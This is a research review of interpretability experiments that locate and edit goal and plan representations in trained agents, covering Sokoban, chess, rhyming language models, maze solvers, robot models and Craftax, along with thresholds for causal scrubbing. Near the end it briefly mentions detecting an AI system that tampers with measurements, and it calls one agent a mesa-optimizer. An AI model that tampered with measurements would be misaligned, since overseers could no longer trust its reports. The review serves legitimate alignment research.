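In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Probes that read the agent's memory did far better than probes that read the board. The memory probes' predictions formed routes that seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward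 from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

To test whether these routes control behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction of travel at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

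| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results varied widely between probes, so the advantage for boxes in layer 1 is less certain than the others. The other results are good evidence that the agent stores a plan and acts on it. But the interventions changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets, so the experiment did not test claim (c).

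In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. They then edited the agent's memory on difficult standard levels to change the direction of a push. This worked in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. Many failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck.

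The researchers also edited the agent's representation of its next target, the closest these studies came to swapping its goal. The edit had the intended effect in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several alternatives. The agent may not store its next target in one place, or the probe may have failed to find the representation, since this probe was much less accurate than the one for box movements.

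The same study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. The researchers found no activations that recorded how good each plan was. Also, the levels where extra thinking time helped were not the ones where A* had to examine more positions.

In Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, members of the same team came closer to finding a search, by reading the agent's weights as well as its activations. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board. Some channels represent pushes in one direction, so a high value on a square means that a box there will go, for example, to the right. The planning process has four parts:

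1. Connections from the input start short pieces of route at the boxes and targets.
2. Connections between channels extend each piece by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

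When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases. The researchers found the same main components in four other agents they had trained separately.

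This is strong evidence for claim (d). The agent generates partial plans, discards bad ones and selects among the rest, which is most of what the 2024 definition requires. The selection is unusual in that the agent prefers shorter routes mainly because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because it stores a higher value for them. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* for a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal search.

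None of these studies shows whether the search could serve another goal. The same connections handle target squares that differ between levels, but this sharing is built into the network, which applies the same weights to every square. The task was always to put boxes on targets, and *Searching for Goals*, a later attempt to retarget an agent in the game Craftax, describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban. A direct test would need a modified game with, for example, red and blue targets and an instruction specifying which to use. The experimenter could then swap the route channels between levels that require the same route but have different instructions.

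### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player makes the third move.

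For each puzzle, the patched-in activations came from a slightly altered board that changed the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker version, so the test targeted computations that simple rules would miss. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers patch one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55.

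One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Its attention pattern contains 4,096 numbers, and setting the one for this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the others to zero had much less effect. Other heads follow the way knights, bishops and rooks move. Blocking the information that leaves the third move's landing square through the heads for the relevant piece reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

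Jenner and colleagues described this as look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined 609 puzzles that had an alternative line. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it compares lines. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh.

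However, which heads mattered depended heavily on the type of position, such as whether the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. This fits Shah's expectation that a trained network's search would be closely tuned to its domain. Claim (c) remains untested because the network was trained only to win at chess.

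Even a working search may not determine what a network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would prefer after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not, and 45.6% of these led to checkmate. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, since the three kinds of test from the earlier study gave similar results. But the late layers favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks, and steering the network against this preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Retargeting only the look-ahead in such a network would leave in place the preference for safe moves, which could override the new goal too.

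### Planning a rhyme

In language models, something like a goal varies all the time. For example, a model completing a rhyming couplet has to end the second line with a suitable rhyme. It could improvise the line and choose the rhyme at the last moment, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) argues that planning requires a representation of the future word that is active early and affects the words leading up to it.

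Researchers at Anthropic found such a representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it" and found activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the ending from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". In a further test, described in Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of them.

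This resembles a goal swap, and it is more relevant to claim (c) than the chess and Sokoban results because the same model can write towards many different words. But a successful swap does not show that the same components compose the line each time. To test that, an experimenter would have to name an intermediate variable, such as the grammatical role the final word must fill, and resample it between lines with different planned words. These results also do not show that the model compares alternative lines.

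Later work found that the effect depends on the model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, steered the activations for a rhyme and checked whether the earlier words in the line changed. These words changed more than random variation in word choice would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined three families of models at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but patching the activations there had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to depend on the rhyming word in the previous line. The information at their line breaks resembles *h* in the apple-and-key agent, which a probe could read but the agent never used. In Gemma-3-27B, path patching traced the transfer of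 the rhyme to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90% of the effect.

Jacopin likewise found no plan at the line break in four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. He replaced all the activations there with those from a matching poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models, some with as few as 1 billion parameters. The results may differ partly because that study used steering, which can push activations further than ordinary inputs do.

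### New combinations of goal and situation

A check that takes less work is to test the agent on new combinations of goal and maze. In the earlier design with 5 goals and 40 mazes, the experimenter keeps 40 of the 200 pairs out of training. If each of those 40 requires a choice between two directions, an agent with one stored response per pair should get about 20 right by guessing. Its chance of guessing at least 36 correctly is less than one in ten million, so a score that high would rule out an agent that only stores a response for each pair.

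A high score would not rule out separate routines for each goal. Every goal still appears in 32 training mazes, and a routine that learned to find the key in those might also find it in the other eight. Claim (c) therefore remains unresolved. Claim (d) is also unresolved, because an agent might respond to a new maze with the stored move for a similar one. The experimenter can make this less likely by choosing new mazes that look like old ones but require different moves. A low score is also ambiguous, since an agent with a general planner could misread the unfamiliar combination and fail.

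Withholding a whole goal from training is a stricter test, provided that the agent can represent that goal. For example, an experimenter could train an agent to reach a red key, a red door and a blue door, and then ask it to reach a blue key. An agent that had learned a separate routine for each goal would have none for the blue key. However, an agent might still succeed by combining a routine for "blue" with one for "key", so the experimenter would have to examine its internals to find out whether it used a general planner.

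The Sokoban agents trained only on 10 × 10 boards but could solve some larger ones. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final part of one network so that it could accept larger boards, and it then solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. In the 2025 study, they multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level. Stored responses to whole boards could not explain these results, but short rules that apply on any board could, and the agent's weights contain such rules for extending routes. The goal in these tests was the same as in training.

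## What tests on trained agents have found

Experimenters have also tried to find and change the goals of trained agents outside Sokoban and chess. These agents include a maze-solver whose target can move, robots that follow written instructions, language models that navigate grids, and an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. Most of these studies test only one or two of the four claims, and several found bypass paths.

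### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Its input was a small colour picture of the maze, and it was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner.

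When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. The number of steps to the cheese affected its choice, and the straight-line distance probably did too, although it would not affect an agent that only compared route lengths.

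A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and picked out 11 that had high values near the cheese. They hypothesised that these channels depend only on where the cheese is. If so, replacing the channels' values with those from another maze should not affect the network's behaviour if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, but often should if it is in a different place.

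Across 200 mazes, donors with the cheese in the same place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases, and donors with the cheese in a different place changed it in 40%. The first figure should have been close to zero, so claim (b), that the representation carries nothing else, is only partly true of these channels. The 40% is harder to interpret, because moving the cheese doesn't always call for a different step. The researchers also counted any change of action, whether or not it was the one the donor's cheese required, so the 40% is not a success rate for swaps.

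An appendix adds a control. The researchers resampled the 11 channels in 30 mazes, did the same with 11 other channels chosen at random, and measured the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares:

| Channels replaced | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

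The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But these channels changed behaviour more than the control channels did even when the location stayed the same, so they seem to carry other information that the network uses. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that the result was weaker than their hypothesis predicted, and suggested that they might have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour in general.

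The test may also have understated the contrast. It averaged over every open square, but the cheese's location probably matters most at a few junctions. The published procedure generates new donor mazes for each channel, so with random cheese locations, the 11 channels would indicate 11 different places and their effects could partly cancel. The same thing happened in the two-door agent when *g* and *b* came from separate donors.

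The appendix describes this experiment as causal scrubbing, but the experiment uses only part of the method. The other 117 channels kept their reference values, so the test could not reveal a bypass path.

### Steering the maze agent

The researchers then removed the cheese and tried to send the network to squares of their choice. They set one activation in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, at the point on the grid that matched the chosen square. In a second version, they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path, so that long and short paths were comparable.

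In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this measure averaged 0.647 with one channel and 0.695 with all 11. These are averages per step, not success rates. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. It might still arrive after a detour. The network was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

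Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other cheese-tracking mechanisms they had not found. These would be bypass paths, so claim (a) is false if the 11 channels are supposed to be the whole goal representation. The study did not test claims (c) and (d). It did not examine how the network finds its way around walls, and rewards in training came only from cheese.

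### Is the location of the cheese a goal?

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels a goal representation, but we could also describe them as representing a fact about the maze. Moving the real cheese changes the channels' values, yet the network's goal is still to reach cheese. Writing a high value into a channel may be more like making the network detect cheese that isn't there than like giving it a new goal.

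Another of their experiments supports this view. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as it did when the researchers hid the cheese. Adding the vector did not have the opposite effect, although we might expect it to if the vector encoded how strongly the network pursued cheese.

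An agent trained to run away from a cat would also need to track the cat, and its channels might look like these. The same kind of edit would then drive the agent away from the chosen square. Whether an agent approaches or avoids an object depends on what the later layers do with the object's location, so we can't infer the goal from the location alone.

On the other hand, the part of a network that finds a route may need only a square to aim for, not the reason for going there. For that part, the square is the goal. Overwriting it would let a developer send a robot to a particular place, but would not be enough for retargeting in Wentworth's sense, because targets such as human values or the user's intention have no location.

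The difference becomes testable once an agent can pursue more than one thing. In the two-door agent, *g* records which door to look for and *s* records where the doors are. Suppose the instruction is "red" and the red door is on the left. Reversing either *g* or *s* makes the agent turn right, but the two respond differently to different donors:

| Activation replaced | Donor: "blue", blue door on the left | Donor: "blue", red door on the left | Donor: "red", red door on the right |
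|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | Turn reverses | Turn reverses | No change |
| *s* | Turn reverses | No change | Turn reverses |
| Final score for turning left | No change | Turn reverses | Turn reverses |

The maze experiment used only the type of donor in the last column, with the same goal but a different layout. Patching in a representation of the goal alone from such a donor should not change the network's action. Patching the cheese-tracking channels did change it, so they behave more like *s*, or like a finished decision, than like *g*.

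### What to fetch and where it is

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used these three types of donor on three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each of the 26 scenes had one object on the left and another on the right, such as an apple and a banana, and the instruction named one of them. The researchers replaced activations at chosen positions and layers and measured how far the robot's planned path shifted towards the other object, where 0 means no change and 1 means complete redirection.

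Different parts of the networks matched different rows of the table. In the early layers, activations at the object's name in the instruction behaved like *g*, and those for the image behaved like *s*. In later layers, activations at other positions in the text behaved like the finished choice of location. The separate component that generates the movements took most of this information from one to three adjacent layers. When the requested object differed but the target was on the same side, replacing what this component read shifted the path by at most 0.022. When the target was on the other side, replacing what it read from a single layer produced over half of the full redirection in one of the models, MolmoBot.

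The study provides fairly good evidence for claim (b). In MolmoAct2, another of the models, replacing the activations at the object's name had little effect when the donor had the same object in a different place. The study also partly supports claim (c). The representation of "target on the left" worked equally well for either object, so the components that read it can serve more than one goal. But with only two possible locations, they may have had little planning to do. The study did not test claim (d), and it did not establish claim (a), because the networks may hold other copies of the goal.

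### Robots with bypass paths

A bypass path can defeat a goal swap even when the experimenter has found activations that matter. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, studied OpenVLA on ten tasks set in the same simulated scene, so that only the instruction determined the goal. They tried to switch the robot to another task by editing its activations, and let it act for a whole episode:

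| Edit | Layers | Episodes redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added at the words of the instruction | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors and one-time replacements | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Replacement repeated at every part of the action | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Replacement repeated at every part of the action | 24 | 15 of 18 |

OpenVLA outputs each action as a series of numbers, one at a time. The first number depends mostly on activations at the words of the instruction in the early layers, and on activations at the last position of the prompt from layer 16 onwards. Replacing the last-position activations at layer 16 moved the first number 95% of the way to its value for the new task, but moved the next five by at most 4%. The positions that produce the later numbers can still attend to the original instruction. The robot never carried out the new task, but an experimenter who measured only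 the first number would have reported an almost perfect goal swap.

*STAGE* (2026) also found that patching layer 16 of the base version of OpenVLA had little effect in 100 examples with a different target. This edit may also have come too late in the network.

Another bypass path leads to something like a stored response. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six robot models after moving objects from their training positions. The robots mostly reached for the old positions. In three of the models, the scene largely determined where the arm went, even when the instruction named a different object. In the other three, the instruction affected where the arm went, but usually sent it to the named object's training position.

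One of the latter three, π0.5, has two routes from the instruction to the movement. One passes through the image positions, where the network can combine the object's name with what the camera shows. The other runs directly from the words to the movement. With both routes open, the gripper closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced the count to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

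The direct route therefore seems to retrieve a remembered place, while the route through the image helps the robot find the object. In the original scenes, both routes lead the robot to the same place, and it still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Tests in those scenes would not have revealed the conflict. Blocking a route is closer to ablation than to resampling, so it could put the network in an unusual state, but that would not easily explain why the robot got better at finding the object.

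Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the effect of the route through the image and removed the effect of the direct route, without retraining the model. On a larger set of tests with moved objects, the robot reached the right object in 52.6% of episodes, compared with 22.0% without these changes. The model could therefore use its goal more effectively than its ordinary behaviour suggested.

A transplant can also succeed because it carries more than the goal. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded activations from π0.5's movement-generating component during one task and wrote them into the same two layers at every step of a different task in a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task, even though the objects in front of it required a different one. In trials with a physical arm, the researchers moved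 the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during recording, and the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials.

The robot almost always abandoned its own task for the donor's, but with a new goal it should have looked for the new object in the current scene. The transplanted activations, like the final score in the two-door agent, appear to contain the movement itself rather than the goal. The effect was weaker in some models, with rates of 52.1% in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5.

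### Language models as agents

Goal swaps have been less successful in language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that single-layer patches never changed the model's action, even though the model did contain information about the goal's location. A probe labelled the goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Because the task was always to reach the goal square, even successful patches would have shown only control over a location, as in the maze study.

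Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, on a grid with a key and a locked door. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points and made the model choose an action immediately. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning explicitly stated a decision, the preference almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

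When the researchers inserted reasoning from another decision, the model usually followed it. Editing the activations during the reasoning gave them much less control. One likely explanation is that the written text is a bypass path. The model can reread its instructions and earlier reasoning each time it produces a word, so the large amount of unedited text may counteract an edit at one point. OpenVLA had a similar problem with its instruction.

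Inserting reasoning does not isolate the goal either, because the inserted text may also describe the grid or recommend a move. A better test would use an environment with several possible targets and change only the target named in the reasoning. The experimenter could then check whether the model pursued that target over many moves and from different starting squares.

### When the goal is in the weights

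All these agents receive something that can vary from run to run, such as an instruction or the location of a target. The agent in *Searching for Goals* receives no instruction and plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. The purpose of the study was to try the retargeting that Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

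The author first trained linear probes to predict which of several possible goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals. The author concluded that the agent does not seem to represent goals explicitly in its activations.

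The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this, because a representation can control behaviour even if it contains no information beyond what is in the input, as *g* does in the two-door agent. The failed steering is better evidence, though it rules out only the directions and strengths the author tried.

Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. A penalty on changes to the weights kept each copy close to the original. The author then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new objective as the fully retrained copy.

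According to *Searching for Goals*, these weights may compute how attractive different actions are for a particular goal, but they seem to produce immediate reactions rather than long-term plans. Strengthening the weights for coal, for example, might only strengthen habits that help the agent gather coal. The paper also suggests that the agent has separate sets of weights for particular goals instead of a common set that could serve any goal. A forum version, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, calls the work preliminary and describes its findings as "goal-specific reflexes".

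If this is right, claim (c) is false of the Craftax agent. But the extra training may have created some of the reflexes, so the transplants do not show that the original agent already had a set of weights for each goal. The transplants also required new training for every objective, so although they modify an agent with little effort, they do not retarget an existing planner.

Activation tests cannot isolate a goal that is fixed in an agent's weights. Suppose the two-door agent had only ever received the instruction "red" and had learned to compute its score for turning left as 3 × *s*. An agent trained to go to the blue door would compute −3 × *s*, so their goals would differ only in the sign of a weight. Resampling *s* could send the first agent to the blue door by misrepresenting the layout, but it could not make the agent prefer blue. A hypothesis with no goal variable would recover 100%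 of the loss under causal scrubbing.

Activation tests could still help find where such a goal has its effect. An experimenter could run both agents on the same input and copy activations from one to the other. Copying *s* would change nothing, since both agents represent the layout the same way, but copying the score would reverse the turn. The goal must therefore lie in the weights between those two points. The same method might work on the Craftax agent and its cow-hunting copy if the extra training left their activations similar enough to exchange.

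The experimenter could also treat the transferred weights as the goal representation and test them against the same claims. If the weights carry only a goal, the agent should keep its other skills, such as finding its way and avoiding monsters. If the planner is shared, the weights for different goals should feed into the same later components. If the agent searches, it should be able to pursue the new goal in situations where its usual habits fail.

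### No test of the whole claim

No published study appears to have applied causal scrubbing to the whole decomposition in a trained agent. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* comes closest, because its inputs vary the requested object and the layout separately. But it replaced one group of activations at a time and left the rest of the network on the reference input.

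An experimenter could extend its design into a full test. Five objects in five places would give 120 layouts and 600 combinations of layout and instruction. For each combination, the experimenter could take the goal representation from a run with the same requested object, the layout from a run with the same arrangement, and everything else from an unrelated run. Obstacles between the arm and the objects would require more planning, and the hypothesis would have to specify the steps the planner takes to avoid them.

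The OpenVLA and π0.5 results suggest that a hypothesis placing the goal at a single position in a single layer would do badly. Later components can often read the instruction directly, so the goal representation would probably have to include every copy of the goal they use. If the representation became so large that it also carried the layout or the chosen movement, the test would count against claim (b).

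## How much preserved performance to require

A full causal scrubbing test of a trained agent's goal and planner would almost certainly score below 100%, so the experimenter would have to decide whether the explanation was good enough. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Published scores are only a rough guide because they depend heavily on how detailed the explanation is and how the experimenter measures the change in performance.

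### Scores that published explanations reached

Redwood Research reported scores of 88%, 84% and 72% for three hypotheses about a transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a network that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. This constant guess would score about 87% on the same scale, higher than two of the hypotheses and nearly as high as the third. The scrubbed network that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess.

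The researchers still considered the explanation meaningful. The intact network is extremely confident, with a loss of 0.0003, and scrubbing preserves much of that confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected the scrubbed network's outputs to be much better than a constant guess after rescaling.

Redwood Research also studied induction, in which a language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan". In the team's first hypothesis, certain attention heads find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance. The team then revised it to let the heads compare three tokens in a row, to let more information from the first layer reach them, and to treat three first-layer heads that attend to repeated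 tokens as a special case. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to improve an explanation of induction in a similar way:

| Change to the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Initial version, which matches a single token | 28.2% |
| Add paths through first-layer heads at the positions already in use | 48.6% |
| Let the heads compare up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
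| Add paths that make any earlier word more likely to reappear | 73.5% |

The final scores of 86% and 73.5% are not directly comparable. The causal scrubbing study chose text in which induction was likely to help and let gains and losses cancel out, whereas the path patching study used ordinary web text and did not let them cancel out.

Narrower claims can score much higher. When GPT-2 small continued the sentence about an organisation's estimate, a hypothesis that only 8 of its 144 attention heads mattered explained 98.0% of the effect. But the hypothesis covered only one sentence template and did not specify what any head computed. A much more specific hypothesis about the path-finding transformer scored nearly 100%, though that transformer was a small network trained on one task.

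### Why detailed claims score lower

Each claim added to a hypothesis permits more replacements, often several layers deep, and each inaccuracy can lower performance further. In the parentheses study, the two partial hypotheses fell 12 and 16 points short of 100%, and the combined hypothesis fell 28 points short, the sum of the two.

The errors from the parts of a hypothesis do not always sum to the error of the whole. The initial induction hypothesis of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had three parts, each about one kind of input to the heads. The parts scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% when tested separately, and 28.2% when tested together. The separate shortfalls from 100% total 133.9 points, but the combined shortfall is only 71.8, so the separate shortfalls must overlap.

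It therefore helps to publish a series of scores, as both studies did. For an agent, the experimenter could begin with the claim about the goal representation, then add claims about the situation, the distance to the target and the predicted result of each move, one at a time. If the score drops from 93% to 60% when the distance is added, that claim is probably wrong, or the experimenter has assigned the distance to the wrong part of the network. A single score of 60% would not show that the problem involved the distance.

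### The dispute over thresholds

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote in the comments on Redwood Research's post that he had become confused about how to interpret causal scrubbing scores. He could not tell whether scores such as 20% and 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. He would have had some sympathy for calling an explanation basically correct if it scored about 95%. He thought the existing explanations might be good enough for aligning AI systems, or might be too incomplete to be useful.

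The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda welcomed the method but worried that it set the bar too high for accepting a circuit, a set of components that performs some task. The two-door agent shows why this concern is reasonable. The claim that *g* holds the goal correctly identifies the main route but omits the bypass path. A test that required perfectly preserved performance would therefore reject it, along with the claim that the goal has no effect.

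In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris argued for a strict bar because a true hypothesis should survive every replacement it permits. The logic is sound, but almost any simple hypothesis about a trained network would fail this test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that if they allowed no change at all, they had to restrict the inputs severely, include nearly every component, or both. We still need a way to tell a slightly wrong hypothesis from a badly wrong one.

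Commenters on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda and two others, had a similar disagreement about a higher figure. Wentworth called Greenblatt's figure of 99% a reasonable everyday standard, and added that a figure with many more nines might be necessary when a lot of information is involved. He thought it would be enough to find a small set of variables through which one part of a network influences another, without a complete explanation. In an agent with no bypass path, *g* would be such a set. Shah replied that researchers do not reach 99% even for pieces of a model's behaviour, at least not with explanations that leave out most of the network.

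Shlegeris later became more pessimistic. In a review of the causal scrubbing work, he doubted that anyone would produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy examples, and wrote that the low scores were part of why his team stopped working on interpretability. He recommended judging methods by their performance on practical tasks, such as detecting whether an AI system has tampered with measurements. Another commenter had found that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic held up quite well when tested. This is consistent with Shlegeris's view, since those are toy networks.

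Some large laboratories have also moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring their progress. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic from fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift was partly due to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

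Even a partial explanation can help such an investigation. Retargeting requires a more complete one, because a developer who overwrites an agent's goal is relying on the agent having no other copy of the old goal that could override the new one.

### The measure decides the score

The bypass test on the two-door agent gives very different scores depending on how we measure the change in output. In this test *g* keeps its value, *b* takes the opposite instruction, and the logit for the correct door falls from 3 to 1:

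| Measure of change | Unexplained effect | Total effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen door | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| KL divergence | 0.170 | 2.715 | 93.7% |
| Loss | 0.265 | 3.000 | 91.2% |
| Probability of the correct door | 0.222 | 0.905 | 75.5% |
| Logit for the correct door | 2 | 6 | 66.7% |

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the intact agent's probabilities for the two doors with the patched agent's.

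As with goal swaps, counting only the chosen door shows which route is stronger, but not by how much. If the route through *g* contributed 1.6 to the logit and the bypass path 1.4, the score would still be 100% by chosen door, but 81.7% by loss and 53.3% by logit.

Scores based on loss also depend on the agent's confidence. If we double the strength of both routes, the bypass path still supplies a third of the logit, but the score by loss rises from 91.2% to 97.9%. A threshold of 95% would reject the original agent and accept the modified one, although the split between *g* and *b* is the same in both. The score by logit is 66.7% for both.

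The percentage increase in loss gives yet another impression of how much performance is preserved. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a finding by the company Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The bypass test raises the two-door agent's loss by over 500%, even though 91.2% of the effect counts as explained.

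The best measure depends partly on how the agent chooses its actions. The bypass test does not affect the agent's behaviour if it always takes the most likely action, but raises its error rate from 5% to 27% if it samples actions according to their probabilities. The logit is more useful for finding a second copy of the goal, because it reveals a weak copy that has not yet changed any choice but might in a harder situation.

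Sometimes a less sensitive measure is preferable. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter proposed comparing all output probabilities instead of average losses. The reply was that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise inside the network, which may be irrelevant to how the network does its task. For an agent, the experimenter could report both the logits and the chosen actions, and decide before the test which one the claim is about.

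### How small errors add up

An agent acts many times in an episode, so a high score for single steps can go with poor results overall. Suppose the scrubbed agent takes the same action as the intact agent with a fixed probability at each step. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the episode, the share of episodes that survive is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps:

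| Agreement per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

To keep 99% of 50-step episodes intact, the agent could afford only about one error in 5,000 steps.

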